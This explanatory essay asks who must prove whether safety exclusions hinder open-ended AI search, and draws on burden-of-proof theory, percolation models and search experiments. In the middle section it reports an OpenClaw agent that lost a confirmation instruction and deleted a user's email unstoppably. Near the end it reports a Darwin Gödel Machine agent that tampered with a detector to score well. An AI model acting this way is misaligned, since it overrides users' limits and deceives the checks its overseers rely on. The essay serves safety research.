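# The burden of proof between discovery and safety in open-ended AI search

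## What is the dispute, and what does a burden of proof decide?

Open-ended search is an AI method for making discoveries without deciding in advance what to look for. A program keeps producing new candidates, building later ones on earlier ones. A candidate can be nearly anything a computer can generate and test, such as a piece of code, a robot controller, a simulated environment, a skill, or a whole AI agent. The method grew out of artificial life, a field whose researchers imitate biological evolution in software. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it, partly because language models are good at proposing sensible variations on existing code and text.

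Some candidates will be unsafe, and whoever runs or oversees the search may want a rule that keeps them out, called an exclusion. An exclusion may prevent harm, but it may also remove a candidate that would have led to a later discovery, and nobody can point to a discovery that never happened. So if one person claims that exclusions severely hinder the search and another claims that they barely hinder it, the evidence will often be too weak to settle the dispute, and the practical outcome will depend on which of them has to prove their claim.

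### The search loop

Most of these searches run the same loop. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier candidates, makes a changed copy, tests the copy, and adds it to the archive if it differs enough from what is already there (many versions also set a minimum for quality). After many rounds, a candidate has a long chain of ancestors, called its lineage. The lineage may include stepping stones, which are ancestors that had little value in themselves.

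POET, a system from 2019, evolves simulated obstacle courses together with the agents that learn to cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites POET as an empirical example of stepping stones, because after these transfers its agents eventually solve courses that direct optimisation cannot solve.

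These researchers, all at Google DeepMind, also give a formal definition of open-endedness. It is relative to an observer, who watches the sequence of artifacts that a system produces and tries to predict the ones to come. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable. In symbols, let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's prediction error on the artifact of time T after seeing only the artifacts up to time t, and let E stand for the expected value. Novelty means:

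∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict is always still to come. Learnability means:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A longer history makes any later artifact easier to predict. A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has worked out the noise's statistics has nothing more to learn. A television that switches from time to time to an arbitrary new kind of noise fails the second, because the old channels don't help predict the next one.

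The definition does not determine how much value a search loses when it excludes candidates. A search that lost a whole class of candidates would remain open-ended as long as the rest of the space kept yielding novel and learnable things, even if the most valuable discoveries were all in the excluded class. However, spaces do run out of novelty. AdA is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and Hughes and colleagues note that its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training because the task space and the agent's network are too limited. An exclusion shrinks the space and could bring on such a plateau sooner, though how much sooner is an empirical question.

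### Five points at which an exclusion can act

Excluding a candidate can mean not generating it, not testing it, not keeping it, not building on it, or not deploying it, though people tend to speak of these as one rule. Suppose a search improves a coding agent by rewriting the agent's source code and scoring each version on a set of programming tasks. One new version no longer asks the user for permission before it runs a command that deletes files, but it also contains a good new method for recovering from failed commands.

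- Generating: the program may not write any edit that touches the permission check. The version never exists, and the recovery method is lost with it unless another edit hits on the same idea. Edits that would have improved the check disappear too. This is over-exclusion, the loss of harmless candidates to an imprecise rule.
- Testing: the version exists as text, but a filter catches it and it never runs. It deletes no files during a test, and nobody finds out how well it would have scored.
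- Keeping: the version runs once in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no outside damage. The researchers see its score, and then the program discards it.
- Building on: the version stays in the archive but cannot become a parent. It still serves as a record, so the search does not mistake the next near-copy for something new.
- Deploying: the search may breed from the version freely. A descendant can inherit the recovery method, regain the check and go out to users, while the version itself never does.

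A rule that acts earlier can prevent more harm, but it also restricts the search more. A deployment rule doesn't restrict the search, but it doesn't help if the agent wipes a disk during testing or if somebody steals the archive.

A failure similar to the one in the example has already happened. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving OpenClaw, agent software with a public registry of skills. A user had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the routine that compresses old context discarded the instruction, and the agent began to delete the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. The agent skipped the same step as in the example, although no search had removed it.

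The measures Sheth and colleagues suggest for open-ended systems act at several of the five points. They would confine exploration to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, let human reviewers decide which artifacts pass to the next round, and limit what a system can do in the real world while oversight matures. These measures probably differ a good deal in how much they restrict discovery, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how much "safety" restricts it.

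### The two claims, and what the nearest authors hold

The exclusion cost is the discovery value that a search loses by running with an exclusion, on the same budget. If "exclusions cripple the search," that cost is near the whole value of the search; if "exclusions are cheap," it is near zero. These positions are best treated as the two ends of a scale, with any actual exclusion falling somewhere on it. Those who have written most directly on the subject hold neither position.

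In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask how far a search can avoid problematic regions of its space, and how much must be given up to reach a given level of confidence in safety. They call this "selective discovery". They also separate two of the five points, since never evaluating a catastrophic candidate is a stricter requirement than not favouring it for reproduction. To show why they have no ready answer, they imagine two societies pursuing the same technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, including better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, which hinders progress.

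The biological evidence that Ecoffet and colleagues cite is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so deliberately shaping the products of an open-ended process afterward can work well. However, the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing for the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues end with "few confident recommendations" and regard the existing experiments as inconclusive on whether creativity and control can be reconciled at all.

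Hughes and colleagues make the largest claim for the value of open-endedness, that any artificial superhuman intelligence must have it. This does not imply the "cripple" claim, because a system can lose some candidates and remain open-ended. They spend a full section on dangers, including discoveries that can also be used as weapons and agents that pursue the wrong goals. They want safety and open-endedness pursued "in tandem", and they treat solutions to these problems as the minimum specification for a system worth building. Their definition also provides some safety, because a system whose artifacts grow too complex for people to follow is no longer learnable for human observers, and so no longer open-ended for them. Yet they also call it an open problem to direct such a search towards any objective while keeping it open-ended, so making the search safe could still limit discovery.

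Sheth and colleagues lean furthest towards caution, though how far is not quite clear. In their abstract, they call for examining the risks before large-scale deployment, a demand that concerns only the last of the five points. In their boxed statement of position, they call for addressing the risks before further development, which could apply to the whole loop.

They also assert an "impossible triangle" in which speed, novelty and safety cannot all be at their maximum, and improving any two necessarily degrades the third. They argue this from the nature of open-ended exploration, not from measurements. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch while its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Those figures describe one fast-growing system at one time. Without a slower or more tightly governed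 version for comparison, they don't show how much novelty is lost for a given gain in safety. Even if the triangle holds, it constrains only a system that already combines the three as efficiently as possible. A wasteful search might become safer without losing speed or novelty.

They also reject the conclusion that the triangle might suggest, that creativity should be broadly limited until safety is fully understood. They say they worry about unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. They describe the sceptical view that safety mechanisms may prove ineffective or so restrictive that the benefits are lost, and reply that they do not want development broadly constrained. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, likewise grants that overly tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes these systems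 valuable.

### Burden, standard and default

If neither claim has been proved, each side can try to win by insisting that the other side must supply the proof. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, write the overall burden as a triple (P, T, S), where P is the set of participants, T the thesis that someone must prove or cast into doubt, and S the standard of proof. The triple does not include the default, which is what everybody does until someone meets the standard.

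Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. In a murder trial, the prosecution has a burden of production, which means it must present evidence of the killing and of guilty intent. If it presents too little, the judge can end the case without sending it to the jury. The prosecution also has a burden of persuasion, which means it loses if the jury is still unconvinced at the end. The burden of production can shift back and forth as each side answers the other, while the burden of persuasion stays with the side that had it at the start.

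The standard of proof is also set separately. *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* (Walton, 2010) gives four standards, as defined in Carneades, a computer model of argument. A scintilla of evidence requires one supporting argument. Preponderance of the evidence requires the arguments for the claim to outweigh those against it. Clear and convincing evidence requires them to do so by a specified margin. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires all of this and also that the opposing weight stay below a specified ceiling. If the arguments for a claim weigh 0.8 and those against it weigh 0.4, with a required margin of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.1, the claim meets the first three standards but fails the last.

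A civil case that Walton discusses in the 1988 paper shows how much the default matters. A customer says that she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove delivery and could not. If the law had required the cleaner to prove that the dress never arrived, the customer might well have won on the same facts.

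The stakes are higher in drug regulation. After contaminated heparin, an imported blood thinner, had killed patients in the United States, a member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that imported ingredients were unsafe. He wanted the importer to show that they were safe. A shipment about which nobody knows anything would enter the country under the rule he complained of, but not under the rule he wanted.

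We can treat an exclusion in an open-ended search the same way. *In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) starts from the idea that a standard of proof is a threshold of probability for taking an action, though it also describes the limits of that idea. Let p be the probability, given everything known so far, that an exclusion would sacrifice little discovery, and let s be the standard, somewhere above one half. Suppose that this loss is the only point in dispute. If the exclusion's supporters bear the burden, it comes into force only when p ≥ s. If its opponents bear the burden, they must show that the loss would not be small, so they block the exclusion only when 1 − p ≥ s, and it comes into force whenever p > 1 − s.

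The two arrangements give opposite results for every p between 1 − s and s. That range covers the middle half of the scale when the standard s is 0.75, and the middle nine tenths when it is 0.95. Someone with little evidence will usually put p near the middle, where the default decides the outcome. Because a stricter standard widens the range, demanding very strong proof from the other side is partly a way of asking for one's own default.

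In an open-ended AI search, someone has to choose what happens by default when there is doubt, because it is unclear what counts as doing nothing. Doing nothing could mean letting the search loop run as it ran yesterday, or declining to run a search that nobody has shown to be safe. Inaction is easy to recognise, by contrast, in an example that Walton takes from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, where a man finds a purse on the pavement and keeps it until the stranger who claims it can describe the contents.

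Courtroom ideas about the burden of proof do not carry over to every argument. Walton and Macagno report that Hahn and Oaksford complained in 2007 of a "hasty transference" of the legal burden to looser everyday discussion. The complaint has force where people only want to find out how strongly to believe something. Two biologists can argue about stepping stones and each end up a little less sure, without any threshold of proof. But a court has to give a judgment, and a laboratory has to decide whether to run its search with the exclusion.

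The distinction between production and persuasion also carries over. Aijaz and co-authors distinguish the burden attached to believing a proposition from the burden of supplying arguments for it. They argue that an uneven burden on belief makes sense only where settling the proposition serves some further purpose, such as guiding action, while an uneven duty to supply arguments often helps even when truth is the only aim. One party could therefore have to supply the evidence while another bears the risk of losing. Whichever side the default favors, the people who run a search hold the archive and the logs, and they can usually rerun it with and without a rule far more easily than an outsider can.

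### What needs proof

The law breaks a charge of murder into elements, and the prosecution must establish each one. The case for an exclusion also has separate parts. For a rule against coding agents that skip the permission check, they would be these:

1. The hazard is real. Agents without the check do damage, in testing or in use, and someone can say roughly how often and how badly.
2. The exclusion prevents it. A filter on edits to the permission code achieves little if an agent can lose the check by another route, as the OpenClaw agent did when its memory filled up.
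3. The exclusion costs little. Two searches with the same budget, one with the rule and one without, end with discoveries of about the same value.
4. No cheaper rule would do. If a bar on deployment stops the same harm, a ban on generating such edits gives up discoveries for nothing, however few they are.

Both of the strong claims about how much an exclusion impedes discovery concern only the third proposition. A laboratory could prove that an exclusion severely impedes discovery without showing that the hazard is imaginary. Likewise, a regulator's proof that the exclusion does not impede discovery at all would leave open whether it works. The propositions also depend on different evidence, with incident reports bearing on the first and paired runs of the search on the third. One party need not carry the burden on all four propositions, and the standard of proof can differ among them.

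## When would removing unsafe candidates cripple a search?

How much discovery an exclusion prevents depends largely on how many routes lead to the things worth discovering. We can picture the search space as a graph in which each node is a candidate and an edge joins two candidates if a single variation turns one into the other. The search starts from a few nodes and spreads along the edges, so a lineage is a path through the graph. An exclusion deletes nodes and every path that runs through them.

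A rule against generating, testing or keeping a candidate deletes its node from the search graph. A rule against building on a candidate keeps the node but makes it a dead end, and a rule against deployment doesn't change the graph. A ban on a type of edit, such as any change to an agent's permission check, deletes edges. A candidate that loses all its incoming edges is effectively deleted, because the search can't reach it.

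### What counts as a cost

If V(B) is the average value of what the search finds on a budget B, say 10,000 tests, and V_E(B) the average value with the exclusion in force, then the exclusion cost is

C(B) = V(B) − V_E(B)

Removing unsafe candidates can make some discoveries unreachable, delay others until after the budget has run out, and reduce the variety among those that remain. Suppose a search for ways to recover from failed commands would find three good methods within 10,000 tests. Each is worth 10 points, and every method beyond the first adds 2 more, because an agent can fall back on it when another fails. The total is 34. Now suppose that removing unsafe candidates makes the first method unreachable and delays the second until 14,000 tests, while the third is still found on time. At 10,000 tests the search has 10 points, a loss of 24, with 10 from the unreachable method, 10 from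 the late one and 4 from reduced variety. At 15,000 tests it has 22 points, and the loss has fallen to 12. Because the loss depends on the budget, an estimate of it is of little use unless the budget is also given.

Removing unsafe candidates can also help a search. A filter that rejects a candidate before testing frees that test for another candidate, so if the excluded region contained nothing useful, the search may find more with the filter than without it.

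A search without safety rules also loses stepping stones. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, point out that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm discards a precursor to wings if it does not improve performance. Searches that also reward novelty lose some too. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, describe four candidates whose behaviour places them at 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a line, in a population that must drop one. Three published algorithms drop the candidate at 11, which nearly duplicates its neighbour at 10. If the last candidate is at 22 instead of 21, all three drop the isolated candidate at 0, and the survivors span 12 units of behaviour when they could have spanned 22. Excluding unsafe candidates changes which candidates enter the population, so it could cause or prevent similar losses among the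 candidates it allows.

### Short searches and long ones

Suppose a harmless discovery has k separate routes leading to it, each with L intermediate candidates, and the exclusion removes each intermediate independently with probability q. A route survives only if all its steps do, which has probability (1 − q)^L. The discovery stays reachable unless every route fails:

P(reachable) = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)^L)^k

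Removing unsafe candidates cripples a search when the routes to a discovery are long and few, but does little harm when they are short and there are several. Suppose a filter removes 5% of candidates. A discovery with a single ten-step route has a 60% chance of staying reachable, and three such routes raise the chance to 93.5%. If the three routes have fifty steps each, the chance drops to 21%, and it would take about 34 separate routes to bring it back to about 93.5%.

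| Search | q = 1% | q = 2.5% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 1 route | 90% | 78% | 60% | 35% |
| 10 steps, 3 routes | 99.9% | 99% | 93.5% | 72% |
| 50 steps, 3 routes | 94% | 63% | 21% | 1.5% |

Removing unsafe candidates may also delay discoveries that stay reachable. In the example of three ten-step routes at q = 5%, a search that cannot tell dead ends from open routes would test all three equally often. If each open route has the same constant chance per test of leading to the discovery, the average wait is about 85% longer than without the exclusion, counting only the cases where at least one route stays open.

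### Which candidates the filter removes

The q in the formula includes harmless candidates that the filter removes by mistake. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe. A perfect filter has q = 1%, and a discovery with three fifty-step routes leading to it has a 94% chance of staying reachable. A filter that removes 95% of the unsafe candidates and 5% of the harmless ones has q = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%, and the chance falls to 14%. About 84% of the candidates it removes are harmless.

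In this example, nearly all of the loss comes from over-exclusion, and a more precise filter would recover it without letting more unsafe candidates through. The loss also depends on whether the filter's mistakes are repeatable. If it wrongly rejects a program one time in twenty at random, the search can submit a near-copy, which will usually pass, so the mistake causes only a short delay. If it rejects every program that contains some harmless phrase, the search can never use those programs as steps.

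The formula also assumes that the filter removes candidates on the route to a discovery at the same rate as candidates in general. Unsafe candidates may be less likely than average to lead to discoveries, for instance because many of them are broken. They may also be more likely to, since an agent with wide permissions can try more things, and many later skills might build on it. If the filter removes 5% of all candidates but only 2.5% of those on the route, the fifty-step search still has a 63% chance of success. If it removes 10% of those on the route, the chance falls to 1.5%.

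Biology gives some reason to expect that more lineages pass through some parts of the graph than others. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* summarises work on populations that move among equally fit gene sequences and concentrate at the best-connected ones. Removing a few of those would presumably do more damage than removing the same number of poorly connected ones, so the share of the archive that a filter removes is a poor guide to how much it harms the search.

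### When the filter removes related candidates together

Safety rules usually bar a type of candidate, so they tend to remove related candidates together. This can make the search less vulnerable to disruption or much more vulnerable, depending on where those candidates lie.

If the ten steps of a route are so alike that the filter accepts all of them or none, the route survives with probability 95% instead of 60%. But suppose the resemblance runs across the routes, so that the filter accepts or rejects the first steps of all three together, and likewise each later step. Three routes then give no more protection than one, and the chance of discovery falls from 93.5% to 60%. In the worst case, every route includes a step that the rule forbids. If improving error recovery always requires changing the permission code at some stage, a ban on such changes closes every route, even if it removes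 only 5% of the space.

In practice, removals can be very uneven. In *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) analysed a mould in which eight mutations can combine in 256 ways. They treated 70 of the combinations as non-viable and found that one mutation was about 25 times more likely to cause death than the other seven.

The worst case occurs in the NK model from theoretical biology, where each gene's contribution to fitness depends on that gene and K others. When K is small and the number of genes is large, certain pairs of mutations obstruct progress whatever the rest of the genome looks like. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that these obstacles close all the long uphill paths, even though the landscape is less rugged than one with random fitness values, where distant peaks often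 stay accessible. A rule of the form "no candidate may do X, whatever else it does" resembles such an obstacle because varying the candidate's other features won't get round it.

### Detours

So far the routes have been fixed in advance, but a search can go around a missing candidate. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) measured how much this can help in a protein. The study covered all 160,000 variants that result from placing any of the 20 amino acids at each of four sites. It allowed only steps that improved the protein and looked at 15 peaks fitter than the natural version. When every step also had to bring the protein closer to its destination, 34% of the variants could reach all 15, compared with 93% when detours were allowed.

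Some detours went through a third amino acid at a site before reaching the final one, which added one step. Others changed an unrelated site and later changed it back, which added two. A detour can therefore allow a search to reach a discovery that would otherwise be unreachable, though it takes longer. If the filter also checks the extra steps, the detour is less likely to survive than the direct route was.

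*Mechanistic Explanations for Restricted Evolutionary Paths That Emerge from Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a detour in 40 of 56 cases (71%) where both direct routes between two gene networks were closed. In both studies, however, a step was closed because it made things worse, and no rule forbade a property shared by all the possible detours. Wu and colleagues also chose four sites that interact unusually strongly and had to estimate the fitness of 6.6% of the variants, so their percentages may not apply even to other proteins.

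The number of detours available depends partly on how the search chooses parents. A search that accepts only improvements can use few of the edges in the graph, while one that keeps anything sufficiently new can use many more. A language model that rewrites several parts of a program at once can skip a missing step, which shortens the route. But if the model keeps proposing the same few edits, the search never uses the extra edges.

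### When a thinned space falls apart

In the worked example, the number of routes stayed at three when their length grew from ten steps to fifty. In many spaces, longer routes are also more numerous, because the search can make the same changes in any order. If a discovery differs from the starting point in ten yes-or-no features, those features can be changed in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order is a route through nine intermediates. A filter that removed half of all candidates would leave each route open with probability 1 in 512, so about 7,000 would stay open on average. The three-route formula doesn't apply here, because the routes overlap heavily, sharing only 1,022 intermediates. Still, Franke and colleagues point out that as features are added, the number of routes grows faster than each one's chance of survival shrinks. Their simulations suggest that at least one direct route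 almost certainly survives once the number of features is large.

This leads to percolation theory, which physicists use to study when a randomly thinned network still hangs together. Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, apply it to a space where each candidate has n yes-or-no features and survives independently with probability p, which is 1 − q in the notation above. As n grows, they find two thresholds:

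- If p > 1/2, all the survivors almost certainly remain connected.
- If p > 1/n, many survivors are isolated, but one giant cluster contains a fixed proportion of them and extends through the space. Below 1/n, only small, separate clusters remain.

The second threshold depends on how many of a candidate's n neighbours survive, which is pn on average. A chain of survivors can keep branching if pn is above one, but soon dies out if it is below. With 100 features, the giant cluster therefore appears once about 1% of candidates survive. At twice the threshold, it holds roughly 80% of the survivors, and the rest are cut off from it.

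The biologist Sergey Gavrilets, in *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes*, treats all sufficiently fit genotypes as level ground and everything else as holes. With enough dimensions, the level ground connects across the whole space, so a population can travel far without entering a hole. In the older picture, evolution climbs peaks and must cross the valleys between them. In Gavrilets's picture, excluding candidates adds holes, but a filter that removes 5% of a space with hundreds of freely variable features does not come close to disconnecting it.

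That is the strongest theoretical case that exclusions do little harm to a search, but it assumes, among other things, that any feature can change at any time. In a bacterial enzyme that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, five mutations together produce strong antibiotic resistance, but only 18 of their 120 possible orders raise resistance at every step. If a discovery needs its steps in one particular order, as when a skill depends on an earlier skill, the search is again limited to a few long routes, however many features its candidates have. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026) likewise finds that high dimension alone is not enough to keep paths open. Open paths became rarer when its simulated genomes stayed the same size but had fewer layers between genes and traits.

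Percolation also ignores differences in score. In *Accessibility percolation on Cartesian power graphs*, Schmiegelt and Krug (2023) derive another threshold for a search that accepts only improvements, which is how much fitter the destination must be than the start before an uphill path is likely to exist. Srivastava and colleagues add that this threshold rises when fewer direct changes are possible between the variants of a gene. A ban on certain edits could make improvements harder to reach in the same way, even if it removed no candidate directly.

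A third assumption is that the search has unlimited time. In a simulation of branching shapes that Srivastava and colleagues cite, 32% of runs were still moving after a million steps, and the rest had stopped on a local peak, although open paths to the target often existed. Yubero, Manrubia and Aguirre (2017), in *The space of genotypes is a network of networks*, find that populations in a sufficiently holey landscape get temporarily stuck in local regions joined by narrow passages. A space can therefore become very slow to search long before it splits into disconnected parts.

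### When many rules combine

Basic percolation also assumes that removals are independent, and how much this matters is disputed. *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) holds that correlations should at worst raise the share of candidates that must survive. Gravner and colleagues find that they can also lower it. In their model, neighbouring candidates may be tied, so that they survive or disappear together. If each candidate is directly tied to an average of half a neighbour, the share needed for a giant cluster falls from 1/n to about 0.5/n. With an average of two tied neighbours, it rises to about 2.9/n, because the ties now link up across the space and a single verdict can remove a large part of it. They derived this informally and checked it in simulations of up to 20 features. The result applies to spaces where very few candidates survive, so we can infer little from it about a filter that removes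 5%.

The basic theory assumes that candidates are removed independently, so it gives the wrong answer for rules that bar combinations of features. A rule such as "no candidate may have both network access and the ability to edit its own code" removes a quarter of the space. If 100 features are split into 50 separate pairs and one such rule applies to each pair, fewer than one candidate in a million survives. Yet the survivors all remain connected, and the shortest path between any two of them is no longer than before. Removing the same share of candidates independently would have left only fragments.

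But if the rules overlap at random, they can contradict one another. Gravner and colleagues give an example with three features in which five rules leave no candidate at all. For large n, they report that some candidates almost certainly survive fewer than n random rules, and almost certainly none survive more than n. A developer who adds rules one at a time, each reasonable by itself, could go rather suddenly from a usable space to an empty one. Someone would notice an empty space, but perhaps not the loss of one valuable region.

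Between n and about 2.77n rules, the average number of survivors is still enormous even though nearly all sets of rules leave no candidates, because a few sets leave huge numbers.

### What each side would have to measure

Someone who claims that excluding unsafe candidates cripples a search would need to show that valuable discoveries require long routes and that few alternative routes exist. A discovery's recorded lineage shows one route, but some of its steps may have been unnecessary, and it does not show how many other routes would have worked. Someone who claims that the exclusion barely hinders the search would need evidence of those other routes, including detours short enough to fit the search budget.

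Both sides need to know what share of the ancestors of valuable discoveries the filter would remove, which may differ greatly from the share it would remove from the whole archive. They should also count the unsafe and harmless candidates it removes separately. If most of the loss comes from removing harmless candidates, the dispute is about the quality of the filter, and the two sides may not disagree about barring unsafe ones.

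The way removals cluster matters more to those who argue that exclusions do little to hinder a search. The probability that at least one route survives cannot exceed the average number of surviving routes. If that average is 0.2, counting every usable detour, the discovery has at most a 20% chance of staying reachable, however the removals cluster. A high average is much weaker evidence that the discovery will stay reachable, because a thousand routes may survive on average and still all depend on one type of candidate. Supporters of an exclusion would therefore also have to show that the routes do not share a step that the rule forbids.

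## What is the evidence that pruning blocks discovery?

The evidence that pruning blocks discovery includes experiments in which a search failed because it discarded candidates that looked worthless. None of those searches discarded candidates for being dangerous, so it is unclear how far the results apply to safety rules. In a smaller set of experiments that barred a whole class of candidates, the loss of variety ranged from almost nothing to about half.

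### Mazes, pictures and obstacle courses

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six rangefinders that detect walls and four sensors that show the general direction of the goal, but it has no view of the maze as a whole. One search favoured robots that finished close to the goal. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It scores a candidate x by the average distance between its behaviour and that of its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, among current and past candidates:

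ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The mazes contain dead ends that run close to the goal, while the correct route leads away from it for a while. A search that rewards closeness to the goal fills up with robots in the dead ends and drops those that have started along the correct route. Novelty search keeps those robots because they ended up somewhere new. It significantly outperformed the goal-directed search in the mazes and in a second task, getting a two-legged robot to walk.

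These mazes are designed to mislead a search for the goal, and many tasks are less misleading. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, evolved controllers for groups of robots that had to gather in one place or share a charging station. Where the goal-directed score did not mislead, novelty search and goal-directed search reached solutions of similar quality. Pruning by score seems to hinder discovery a lot when the score ranks the necessary ancestors last, and much less otherwise.

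In the Picbreeder experiment, the researchers knew that the target was reachable because the same software had already produced it. Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures, each generated by a small network of mathematical functions that computes the brightness of every point. The site shows 15 variants at a time, and the visitor chooses which ones will have offspring. Visitors can also continue from pictures that others have published. One lineage led to a picture of a skull after 74 generations, through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

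Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again, using each picture as a target. A program replaced the human visitor and favoured candidates that matched the target point by point. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs |
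|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The matching program succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest picture and left only five connection weights to find, so it was not simply broken. It had trouble otherwise because the early ancestors of a picture look nothing like it, and a program that rewards resemblance removes them. Even the successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals, which could make later improvements harder.

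The 74 generations that led to the Skull amount to about 1,110 pictures, while the 20 automated runs tested 90 million and never found it. This comparison is biased in Picbreeder's favor, however, because its visitors were not aiming for a skull and would have been happy with many other pictures. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. They suggest judging the system by how consistently it produces interesting pictures of any kind.

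If a rule had barred the dish-shaped ancestor, Picbreeder would probably have lost the Skull, but its visitors might have found something equally good instead. The experiment shows that a particular discovery can depend on an unlikely-looking ancestor, but not how much total value would be lost by excluding that ancestor.

POET, the system of evolving obstacle courses, offers a similar comparison. Its agents eventually solve some courses that direct training fails on. But direct training keeps the agent on a single course from start to finish, which rules out every stepping stone from the other courses, and hardly any safety rule would remove that much.

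### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More recent evidence comes from coding agents that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent, a language model with fixed weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

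The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and had begun to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. The improvements also worked with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one.

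Zhang and colleagues tested whether the archive mattered by running a version without one, which always modified the most recent agent that could still edit code. The full system outperformed it on both benchmarks. They explain that without an archive, one bad modification makes every later improvement harder.

That result is weaker evidence against pruning than it appears, because the version without an archive keeps only the newest agent, even when that agent is poor and an earlier one was better. A search that always built on the best agent so far would be a better test of pruning by score.

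The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is more direct evidence. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet the line later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line at round 4. But the scores are noisy. An agent that solves 40% of tasks, tested on 60 of them, has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small dip may not mean that the agent was worse. The search might also have reached the same features by another route. Checking this would require repeating the search many times, and a single run takes about two weeks.

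Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give a more general reason to distrust pruning by score, which is that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Like the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine, their system chooses parents by pooling the results of an agent a with those of all its descendants:

CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

Here S is the number of tasks that the agent and its descendants passed, and F is the number they failed. If an agent passed 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 37 of 50, it gets 40/60, or 67%. A rule that pruned agents by their own scores might have removed this one before it had any descendants.

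The main comparison in this work tests the evaluator, not the archive, since both searches have an archive. A search whose code reviewer evolved alongside its coding agents reached 82.1% on held-out tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, while a search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0%. When a better reviewer replaces the current one, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer but keeps all the agents, so an agent that scored badly under a poor reviewer can still become an ancestor of later agents. A laboratory could correct a faulty safety filter in the same way if it could store the rejected candidates safely.

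### Pruning by score and pruning by hazard

All these searches drop candidates because they score badly, look wrong or are out of date. A safety rule drops candidates because they might do harm. Many weak candidates are safe, and a harmful one can score well, as one agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine did by tampering with a detector. The experiments show that some kinds of pruning hinder discovery, but they don't show how much a safety rule would hinder it.

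A safety rule could block discovery as much as the score did in the maze if valuable discoveries could only be reached through dangerous candidates. This may be true in some fields, but these experiments can't show it because none of them labelled the ancestors as safe or dangerous.

A misleading score removes some candidates and also favours the wrong ones. In the maze, it directed the rest of the budget towards robots in dead ends. A filter that rejects 5% of candidates doesn't change how the search chooses among the others, so it will probably do less damage, unless it removes a step that every route requires.

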